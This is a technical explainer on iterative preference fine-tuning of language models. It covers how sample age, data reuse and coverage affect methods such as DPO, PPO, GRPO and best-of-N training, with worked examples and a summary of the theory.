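# Data reuse and staleness in iterative preference fine-tuning of language models

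## How iterative preference fine-tuning makes and ages its data

Preference fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. It makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that people prefer. In the iterative form, the model writes a batch of outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimiser updates the model's parameters according to the ratings. The cycle then repeats with the updated model.

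The first parameter update on a batch changes the model, so the unused outputs in that batch come from an earlier version. Generating fresh outputs would fix this, but it is slow, so developers have good reason to get more training out of each batch. However, old outputs can slow learning or keep the model close to what it used to write.

### One round with one prompt

Given the prompt "Write a text message asking my neighbour to turn the music down," the model writes four messages. One threatens to call the police, one reads "Turn it down.", one asks politely, and one asks politely and mentions an early shift the next morning. A second model, the reward model, scores them −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.9, in that order. Training then makes the last message, and others like it, more probable. Some methods also make the threat less probable. A real round does this for many prompts at once.

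Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs, and they write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$. The version that generated the four messages is the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The version being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The two are identical when the round begins and differ after the first update. A third version, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the model from which fine-tuning started, and training discourages $\pi_\theta$ from moving far from it.

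The scores go back to human choices. People read two outputs for the same prompt and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, relates such choices to scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For the two polite messages, the difference in score is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69, so about seven readers in ten would choose the one with the early shift. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only differences matter (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded choices, where $y_w$ is the output that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The reward model can then score new outputs without a human reader. In mathematics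 and programming, a checker that compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code, can replace the reward model.

### The objective and the losses

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for its human readers, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end in text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

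$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over outputs that $\pi_\theta$ writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets how much each unit of separation costs. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

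$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the model could write only two of the messages, the threat with probability 0.9 and the better, early-shift message with probability 0.1. With $\beta=1$ and the scores above, the solution raises the early-shift message's probability to 0.53, and the penalty keeps it from reaching 1.

The sampling policy does not appear in this solution. In theory, the common training methods all aim at the same optimal policy, but Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that reaching it would require full data coverage and infinite computation. Coverage is roughly how much probability the sampling policy gives to the outputs that the desired policy would write. The age of the data therefore affects how close a finite run gets to the optimal policy,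 and how quickly. Both also vary between methods, each of which minimizes its own loss.

The simplest is imitation of filtered outputs. In best-of-N training the model writes $N$ outputs per prompt, the reward model picks the best one, $y^*$, and training raises its probability:

$$L=-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The method discards the other $N-1$ outputs. Lambert, who uses the older name rejection sampling, reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt.

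Reward-weighted regression keeps all the outputs and imitates each in proportion to its exponentiated score:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With $\beta=1$, the early-shift message has ten times the weight of the threat. But the threat's weight is still positive, so no term in the loss directly lowers the threat's probability.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, and widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected output, measured relative to the reference policy:

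$$L=-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This formula does not include the sampling policy, and DPO can train on outputs from any source. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) count this among its advantages in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The loss does contain a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of poor outputs.

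REINFORCE, the oldest of the reinforcement-learning methods in this group, multiplies the log-probability of each output by its reward minus a baseline $b$, for instance the average reward of the batch:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The four messages have an average reward of 0.7, so the threat and the curt message get negative multipliers and become less probable. Pure REINFORCE takes one gradient step on an output and then discards it, because the expectation is over outputs of the current policy.

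Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) relaxes that requirement. For each token it computes the importance ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the sampling policy wrote it:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. PPO computes it with the help of an additional trained model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has left a narrow band around 1. According to Lambert, one to four gradient steps per batch are common.

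Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped loss and drops the additional model. It compares each output with the other outputs for the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This gives the four messages advantages of about −1.3, −0.6, 0.5 and 1.4, and every token in a message receives that message's advantage. The standard version also adds the KL penalty to the loss.

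### A large batch used once, a small batch used often

The age of a sample is the number of gradient steps between the policy that generated it and the policy now training on it. A sample is on-policy if its age is zero and off-policy otherwise. Data can become old in two ways, and Tajwar and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish them.

On the first route, a round produces a lot of data. If the model writes 512 outputs and the optimiser works through them in mini-batches of 64, it takes eight gradient steps. The first mini-batch has age 0 and the last has age 7, although the optimiser uses no output twice. On the second route, the round is small and the optimiser goes over it again. With 64 outputs and four passes, the optimiser uses the same outputs at ages 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model can overfit to these repeated outputs, a risk the first route lacks.

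Let $B$ be the number of samples per round, $M$ the size of a mini-batch and $T$ the number of passes. The refresh interval, the number of gradient steps before new samples arrive, is then

$$S=T\times\frac{B}{M}$$

and ages run from 0 to $S-1$, with an average of $(S-1)/2$. $B$ has to count the samples that enter training. In best-of-4 training three of every four outputs drop out, so 512 generated outputs leave 128 to train on, and with $M=64$ and one pass the refresh interval is 2 and not 8.

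Four runs, each with a budget of 4,096 training samples and $M=64$, compare as follows.

| Samples per round (B) | Passes (T) | Rounds | Refresh interval (S) | Gradient steps | Ages | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 0–7 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 4 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0–3 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 0–31 | 15.5 |

The run with 64 samples and four passes has younger data than the run with 512 samples and one pass, but it uses each sample four times. A run can therefore have high reuse or high age without much of the other. The last run has both. If its mini-batches keep their order across passes, a sample from the first mini-batch is used at ages 0, 8, 16 and 24.

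All four runs consume the same number of samples, but two of them take four times as many gradient steps. If every run instead stops after 64 steps, the two runs with one pass have used 4,096 samples and the two with four passes have used 1,024. A method can therefore outperform another at equal samples but do worse at equal gradient steps, or the reverse. Equal samples is the natural basis for comparison when generation is the bottleneck, and equal steps is the natural basis when the optimiser is.

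Published plots of data reuse compare runs by either samples or gradient steps. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied the number of 512-sample mini-batches per round from 1 to 64. Every run in the main comparison took 256 steps and used about 130,000 samples, so neither could explain a difference. For the reuse experiments, with one, two or three updates per mini-batch, they plotted success against the number of samples. At every point on that plot, a run with three updates had done three times as much training as a run with one. A gain there shows that reuse can help when the optimiser would otherwise be idle, but not that an old sample is as useful as a new one. Tajwar and colleagues plotted their reuse runs against gradient steps, which puts reuse at a disadvantage. At the same step, a run with eight passes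 has used an eighth as many samples as a run with one pass.

### Why counting steps is not enough

Age counts updates but doesn't measure how far each one moves the policy. Ten steps at a high learning rate can change a model more than a hundred at a low one. Steps also tend to change the model more while it is still improving quickly than near the end of a run. A refresh interval of 8 may therefore be harmless in one experiment and damaging in another.

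How old data can safely get also depends on model size, so a safe age for one model is a poor guide to another. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated their summarisation runs with models of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model ended far from the best combination of quality and KL divergence when rounds lasted 16 or 32 mini-batches, while the largest stayed close to its best even at 64. Each training step may move a large model less, or a large model may cope better with the same movement, but these runs can't separate the two explanations.

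A useful second measure is the KL divergence between the current policy and the sampling policy. Return to the model that can write only two messages, and suppose that a few steps have raised the better one from 0.1 to 0.3. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is

$$0.3\,\log\frac{0.3}{0.1}+0.7\,\log\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.15$$

and it comes out the same whether two steps or two hundred brought the change about. (The order matters: measured from the old policy to the new, it is about 0.12.) The reference policy plays no part here. A model can be far from its starting point and still be close to the policy that wrote its latest batch.

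Tajwar and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the sampling policy in a small artificial problem, in which a policy chose sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward function was known exactly. With best-of-N training, larger rounds led to higher peaks of KL divergence, so the two measures agreed. They should mostly agree across runs that share a model and a learning rate. The KL divergence is mainly useful for comparisons across models, learning rates and stages of training.

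The divergence between the old and new policies also takes little extra computation to estimate. PPO already needs each token's probability under both policies, and the code in Lambert's book approximates the divergence as half the average squared difference between the logarithms of those probabilities. However, the estimate uses only text that the old policy wrote. If the current policy has started to produce a new kind of answer, the old batch may contain no example of it, and the change then affects the estimate only by lowering the probability of other answers.

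There is a theoretical reason to prefer divergence to step counts as well. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much a policy $\pi$ improves on the policy $\mu$ that generated its data:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\geq\; L'_\mu(\pi)-4\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $L'_\mu(\pi)$ is the improvement estimated from the old samples. Rewards lie between $-\xi$ and $\xi$. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, here over the next token given the text so far, $s_t$. The formula sums over tokens, so the same small gap per token weakens the guarantee more in a long answer than in a short one. The step count does not appear in the formula.

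The bound is a reason to measure divergence, but it is too loose to be a good guide to how much divergence a run can tolerate. A gap of 0.001 at each of 500 tokens already makes the penalty $2\xi$, the whole range of possible rewards, yet nobody would expect real training to collapse at that point. The same work also warns that a smaller divergence does not by itself make an update better.

### Other things that can be old or foreign

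A sample has an age only if it came from an earlier version of the model in training. Many preference datasets contain text from other models. Lambert describes two openly documented models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data pairs preferred outputs from Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters with rejected outputs from a much smaller model with 0.6 billion. Such data is off-policy from the first step, but its difference from the model in training can't be measured in gradient steps, so findings about samples that are eight or thirty-two steps old may not apply to it.

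Labels can be old even when the samples are new. A reward model trained on human comparisons collected before the run may score an output the policy has just written. Tajwar and colleagues stress that even fully on-policy preference training relies on a fixed, learned reward model of this kind. If the policy has since begun to produce kinds of text that the comparisons did not include, the reward model may score new samples incorrectly.

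Developers usually keep the reference policy old on purpose, to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started, but they sometimes update it. In their DPO runs, Lanchantin and colleagues either kept the reference fixed or replaced it whenever they updated the policy that generates samples. With a moving reference, the DPO loss compares the model with a recent version of itself and no longer keeps it close to the original model. A fixed reference can be thousands of steps behind the model whether the samples are fresh or stale. The terms are easy to confuse because programmers often call $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the reference too, and Lambert adds a note to his PPO code for that reason.

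### From offline to fully online

Most training regimes can be ordered by their refresh interval, $S$. Offline training is at one end, where $S$ is infinite and all the outputs exist before the first update. If the starting model wrote them, their age increases with every step. Iterative training on a whole dataset comes next. The model answers every prompt and trains on all the answers before writing new ones.

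Lanchantin and colleagues also tested settings between this extreme and the opposite one. They copied the parameters of the model in training to the generating model every $s$ steps, where $s$ is their symbol for the refresh interval. They used values of infinity, 100, 10, 5 and 1, though not all of them on every task, and they call the settings between infinity and 1 semi-online. Sample ages run from 0 to 99 at $s=100$ and from 0 to 4 at $s=5$. At $s=1$, training is fully online and every sample has age zero.

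Asynchronous training saves time by having some processors generate text while others train, with neither group waiting for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that, with a model of 7 billion parameters, a library built for generation produced text twelve times faster than a popular training library. In their asynchronous design, the model trains at each step on outputs from one step earlier, so new samples arrive constantly but each has age 1, just above the age of 0 in fully online training. In general, if the optimiser works on the previous round's batch while the next one is being generated, ages run from $S$ to $2S-1$ instead of 0 to $S-1$.

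Papers on asynchronous training mostly report this delay rather than the refresh interval, so the same number can mean different things. In *GAC* (2026), which used mathematics problems with checkable answers, $s$ is a fixed lag of 0, 8, 16 or 32 optimisation steps. At a lag of 8, every sample is eight steps old, whereas a refresh interval of 8 gives an average age of 3.5 steps. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), also on mathematics, instead trains only on outputs whose policy lags by at most $k$ versions. It separates the lag that builds up while the model is still writing, because a long output can span several updates, from the lag that builds up while the finished output waits for the optimiser. When updates occur during writing, a single output may contain tokens from more than one version of the policy, so one age no longer describes it.

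In current systems, even data of age zero only approximately matches the policy being trained. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model use different numerical routines and precision, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. Lambert treats this as a second mismatch, in addition to the one that updates cause. It matters more in long outputs, where the small differences per token add up. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models that act as agents, treats the gap as permanent. Its KL penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the data, as the generating program actually ran it, which makes that distance part of the training objective.

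## What the samples cover and what they leave out

Fresh sampling keeps the data up to date and also changes which outputs the optimiser trains on. Suppose the model writes a certain high-reward output with probability 0.001. A batch of 1,000 samples for that prompt will leave it out with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If the batch does contain it, and a round of training raises its probability to 0.01, a fresh batch of 1,000 will leave it out only about 0.004% of the time and will contain it ten times on average. The old batch will still have only one or two copies, however often the optimiser goes over it.

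In practice, a round rarely samples 1,000 outputs for one prompt. With four samples, the chance of missing this output is 99.6% before the round and 96% after it. Training on so few outputs per prompt works only because what the model learns from one output or prompt carries over to others, so a useful measure of coverage has to account for this.

### Two measures of coverage

The simplest measure is a density ratio, the target policy's probability for an output divided by the sampling policy's, at the output where this is largest:

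$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. In the earlier example with two messages, the target gives the early-shift message probability 0.53 and the starting model gives it 0.1, so $C$ is 5.3. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret $C$ as roughly how many outputs one must draw to get a high reward by chance. If the samples come from the reference policy and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $C$ is at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With a reward range of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 22,000. A weaker penalty allows the target to be further from the reference policy, which may then cover it worse.

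The density ratio treats every output as unrelated to every other. A language model instead represents outputs by numerical features, and what it learns from one output affects others with similar features. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, therefore define coverage by features. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a vector of $d$ features, and let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be its covariance matrix over the outputs of $\pi$, measured around the mean for each prompt. Their coverage is the smallest $C$ for which

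$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\;\preceq\; C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

In words, any combination of features varies at most $C$ times as much among the target's outputs as among the sampled ones. Variation matters because preference training learns from the difference between two outputs for the same prompt. If all the sampled outputs are equally polite, training can't learn from comparing them how much politeness is worth.

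Suppose the only feature is whether a message gives a reason, and the target policy gives one in half its messages, so the feature's variance is 0.25. If the sampling policy gives a reason once in a thousand messages, its variance is about 0.001 and $C$ is about 250. If it gives a reason in a fifth of its messages, its variance is 0.16 and $C$ is 1.6, even if it almost never gives a particular reason, such as an early shift. Feature-level coverage is never worse than the density ratio and can be far better.

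### Why offline training needs wider coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used density ratios to distinguish two kinds of training. Offline contrastive methods, such as DPO on a fixed dataset, train the policy directly on stored pairs. The online methods they analyzed fit a reward model to the same pairs and then train the policy on its own outputs. They proved that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference policy must give reasonable probability to everything that any policy might write. For the online methods, it is enough for the reference policy to cover the policies within a certain KL divergence of it.

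A three-output example adapted from their proof shows why. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. People like A and B equally. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed, so it is the same for a policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). But the second policy sometimes writes C, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. Real language models give every output some probability, so in practice the divergence is finite. If the reference policy wrote C with probability $10^{-12}$, it would be about 5.

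The drift shows up in online training because output C makes up a fifth of the policy's new samples, and the KL penalty, which is computed on those samples, pushes C's probability back down. The separate reward model also limits drift. If its scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, as Song and colleagues assume, the trained policy's divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has no such bound. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on outputs from the reference policy, the loss in performance is of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for both methods, but the coefficient $C$ has to cover all policies for DPO and only those near the reference for the online method.

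This result doesn't compare samples eight steps old with samples thirty-two steps old. The online method also receives no fresh preference labels, so its advantage comes from fresh outputs and a bounded reward model together. Song and colleagues leave to future work the methods that collect new labels during training, and they do not claim that online training strictly requires coverage near the reference policy.

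The hybrid method HyPO adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new outputs from the current policy to estimate and penalise its KL divergence from the reference policy. The new outputs need no labels because they are used only for this penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger.

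The chat results were weaker. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also did worse than PPO on summarisation, so controlling the KL divergence seems to explain only part of online training's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

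Shared features can also let a model generalize from offline data to outputs the data leaves out. One simulation had 100 outputs described by 16 features, with training pairs drawn from only 50 of the outputs. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best output, which was not among those 50. A second simulation had 500 outputs unrelated to one another and trained DPO on pairs from half of them. DPO moved probability to the unseen half without any information about which of those outputs were good.

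### How coverage can improve from round to round

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. Kim and colleagues ask what happens to it when the sampling policy itself improves. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and also the reference policy, the features are fixed, and training changes only $\theta$. The target has parameters $\theta^*$, at a distance of at most $R$ from the initial ones. Let $C(r)$ be the worst feature-level coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$ of it. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is never more than $e^{2r}$.

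They start with a limit on what anyone can learn from the initial policy alone. Given $n$ labelled pairs from $\pi_0$, every method has, on the hardest problems of this kind, an expected error of at least the order of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\;\gtrsim\;\min\!\Big(\frac{C(R)}{n},\,\frac{1}{d^2}\Big)$$

A better loss or optimiser can't avoid this, because the data doesn't contain the information. The bound is for the worst case, where the initial policy is chosen to make the relevant outputs rare. An ordinary dataset may be much easier.

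On-policy DPO, in their version, has the current policy write $n$ pairs in each round. An oracle labels them, and the next policy is the one that minimises the DPO loss on those pairs alone. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, then with high probability the next is within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2\;=\;\frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

and $A$ collects the number of features, the penalty coefficient and some logarithms. A smaller error means better coverage, better coverage makes the next batch more informative, and a more informative batch makes the error smaller again.

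A toy calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It sets $C(r)$ to its maximum, $e^{2r}$, starts at $r=3$, and uses a batch size that gives $A/n=0.01$. The second column below follows the formula with a fresh batch each round. In the third column, every batch comes from the initial policy and the learner pools them all.

| Batches so far | Error, fresh batch each round | Error, all batches from the initial policy |
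|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The initial policy would need about 315 batches to match the error of 0.11. However, with batches a third of the size, the first round gives a bound of 3.5, which is worse than the starting distance of 3, and the argument never gets going. This is the coverage threshold in the theorem of Kim and colleagues. Once $n$ exceeds an amount proportional to $C(R)$, and with $\beta$ of order $1/R$, the error after $K$ rounds satisfies

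$$\|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2\;\lesssim\;\max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{n},\;R^2\eta^{2K}\Big),\qquad 0<\eta<1$$

up to logarithms. The second term shrinks geometrically, by the same factor each round. The first is a floor set by the noise in a single batch, and initial coverage no longer appears in it.

To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, an offline learner, which samples only from the initial policy, needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. Poor initial coverage can increase both requirements, but it multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term only for the offline learner. Under a slightly stronger condition on $C(r)$, on-policy DPO can also use smaller batches in the middle of training, as long as the first and last are large.

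### Fresh rounds against repeated passes

Kim and colleagues first tested the idea on the same summarisation task as HyPO. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two summaries per prompt, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the better one. The on-policy run did this for five rounds, while the baseline made five passes over the data from the first round. On average over five runs of each, the on-policy model gained steadily in reward and in win rate against the starting model, while the baseline levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

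The chat experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and another reward model, ArmoRM. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation replaces DPO's either-or labels with the reward model's estimate of the probability that each output would win. REBEL fits differences in reward directly.

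| Method | Fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 (3 passes) | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 (3 passes) | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 (5 passes) | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

Each run with fresh data finishes with a higher score than its fixed-data counterpart. But after five rounds of training on summarisation, the on-policy run had seen five times as many distinct samples as the baseline in the same total number of passes. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of newer samples, more samples and less repetition. A baseline trained once on each of five separate batches from the initial policy would have isolated the effect of newer samples. Neither experiment measured coverage, so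 the rising scores are consistent with the theory but do not confirm its mechanism.

The runs are also only loosely "on-policy", since each round trains on a whole dataset in mini-batches of 128, and the model changes while the data stays fixed. The gains come from refreshing the data between long rounds and don't show that every update needs samples from the current model (age zero).

Kim and colleagues attribute REBEL's decline after round three to a different cause. REBEL replaces the reference policy with the latest policy each round, so the effect of the reward accumulates. After $K$ ideal rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, and it would eventually produce only the highest-scoring output. Fresh data can't correct this, because the objective's target moves further each round. The calibrated version of REBEL subtracts the reward already incorporated into the policy,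 and it was still improving at round five.

### How far the theorem's premises hold

The oracle in the theorem labels pairs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the true reward. With a different oracle, the policy converges just as fast to that oracle's preferences. In practice the oracle is usually a fixed reward model, with the same errors in every round. Kim and colleagues have a parallel theorem for training on reward differences, in which the error bound includes a term for the reward model's error. Neither more rounds nor larger batches reduce that term.

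Assuming fixed features is a bigger simplification. It means that training changes only the network's last layer and that the DPO loss is convex, so each round has a single solution that an optimiser can find. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning larger parts of a network behaves similarly. But ordinary training also changes the features, so two policies that looked close under the old features may differ in ways that the coverage measure misses.

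The target must also lie in the policy class, meaning that some $\theta$ reproduces it exactly. Otherwise the result needs an extra error term. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows a related result for imitation, where a model learns from an expert's outputs. Offline imitation inevitably suffers when the expert's data has poor coverage, while online imitation depends on how well the base model covers the target. This difference also holds only under added structural assumptions, similar to those above.

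The batch requirement is the hardest to take literally. Its formula contains a factor of at least about $52\,d^2$ for ordinary Euclidean distance. With 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, this comes to roughly 900 million pairs per round, before multiplying by $C(R)$. No preference dataset is close to that size. The formula is an upper bound, so far fewer pairs may be enough, as the experiments suggest. The theorem therefore supplies a mechanism, but developers can't use it to choose a batch size.

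### When the first batch misses the good outputs

In the opening example, the first batch had a 37% chance of containing no copy of the high-reward output. When that output is missing, every comparison is between poorer outputs, and DPO makes the better ones more probable. If the missing output shares features with outputs in the batch, training may raise its probability too, as in the simulation with 16 features. Otherwise, the next batch comes from a policy that is no more likely to produce the missing output, and perhaps less.

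The theorem's threshold rules out this problem by assumption, because it requires a batch large enough to contain the information. Foster and colleagues call this kind of exploration passive because the model samples from its current policy with no mechanism for seeking novel outputs. They cite a lower bound showing that online DPO can need on the order of $\min(C,\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta})$ labelled outputs, where $C$ is the density ratio for the reference policy, even when there are few features. Repeated on-policy sampling therefore does not remove the initial labelling needed for discovery, although Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that avoids it in theory.

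Coverage can get worse during training even when the base model often produces the best outputs. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt in which the base model gives the optimal outputs a probability of at least one in six. They train it using REINFORCE with exact gradients, so there is no stale data or sampling noise. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the optimal outputs first becomes exponentially small and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the early fall.

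Such a fall can start with only three possible outputs. Suppose the best has reward 1 and probability 0.17, a good one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.70, and a bad one has reward 0 and probability 0.13. REINFORCE raises the good output's logit about twice as much as the best one's because the policy produces the good output about four times as often. After one exact step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.82, but the probability of the best output falls from 0.170 to 0.1685.

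Huang and colleagues prove that resetting the reference policy to the latest policy, together with a strong penalty, can prevent the collapse. If training solves each penalised problem accurately enough, for most prompts every later policy produces an optimal output at least half as often as the base model. This seems to conflict with the account of REBEL's decline because the two groups have different goals. Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, so they count a policy concentrated on the best outputs as a success. Kim and colleagues want a particular balance between reward and closeness to the original model, and such a policy favours reward too heavily.

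### Why old batches may still be worth keeping

The algorithm in the convergence theorem discards each batch after one round, which simplifies the proof. But the theorem compares this algorithm only with learners that sample solely from the initial policy, not with one that samples from the newest policy and also keeps the earlier pairs.

Under the theorem's premises, the earlier pairs remain valid. The probability that people prefer A to B depends on the two texts and the prompt, whichever version of the model wrote them, so an old pair still carries correct information about $\theta^*$, though perhaps not much. In the toy calculation, if each batch contributes information in proportion to $1/C(r)$ and the learner pools all five fresh batches, the error after round five falls from 0.11 to about 0.08. Nearly all of the gain comes from the third and fourth batches, and the first contributes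 less than 0.2% of the total information. The online DPO that Foster and colleagues describe does keep the earlier pairs, adding each new pair to the existing dataset before the next update.

The premises do not fully hold for a real network, so pooling can do harm. If no parameter setting fits all the preferences, training must trade some off against others, and a large number of early pairs makes it fit distinctions among outputs that the policy no longer produces.

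## Best-of-N training over several rounds

In best-of-N training, the sampling policy determines which outputs win and therefore what the model learns to imitate, whereas the KL-penalised objective has the same solution whichever policy generated the samples. Training on old samples limits how good the model can become, and in an idealised case simple algebra gives the limit.

### The distribution of the winner

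Fix a prompt, and let $F(r)$ be the probability that an output from the sampling policy scores $r$ or less. The best of $N$ independent outputs scores $r$ or less only when all $N$ do, so

$$P(\text{best of } N \text{ scores at most } r)=F(r)^N$$

A single output has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of the sampling policy's outputs, while the best of four has a chance of $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9%.

If no two outputs tie, the probability that a particular output $y$ wins is

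$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x)=N\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,F(r(x,y))^{N-1}$$

because any of the $N$ draws may be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must score lower. With $N=4$, a median output becomes half as probable and an output at the very top four times as probable. No output can become more than $N$ times as probable in one round. In the terms of the density ratio, the sampling policy always covers its own best-of-N target well, but the target is never far away.

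The KL divergence from the sampling policy is the average of $\log(NF^{N-1})$ over the winners. Among winners $\log F$ averages $-1/N$, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 for $N=4$ and 4.55 for $N=256$. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the formula is exact for continuous rewards and an upper bound otherwise.

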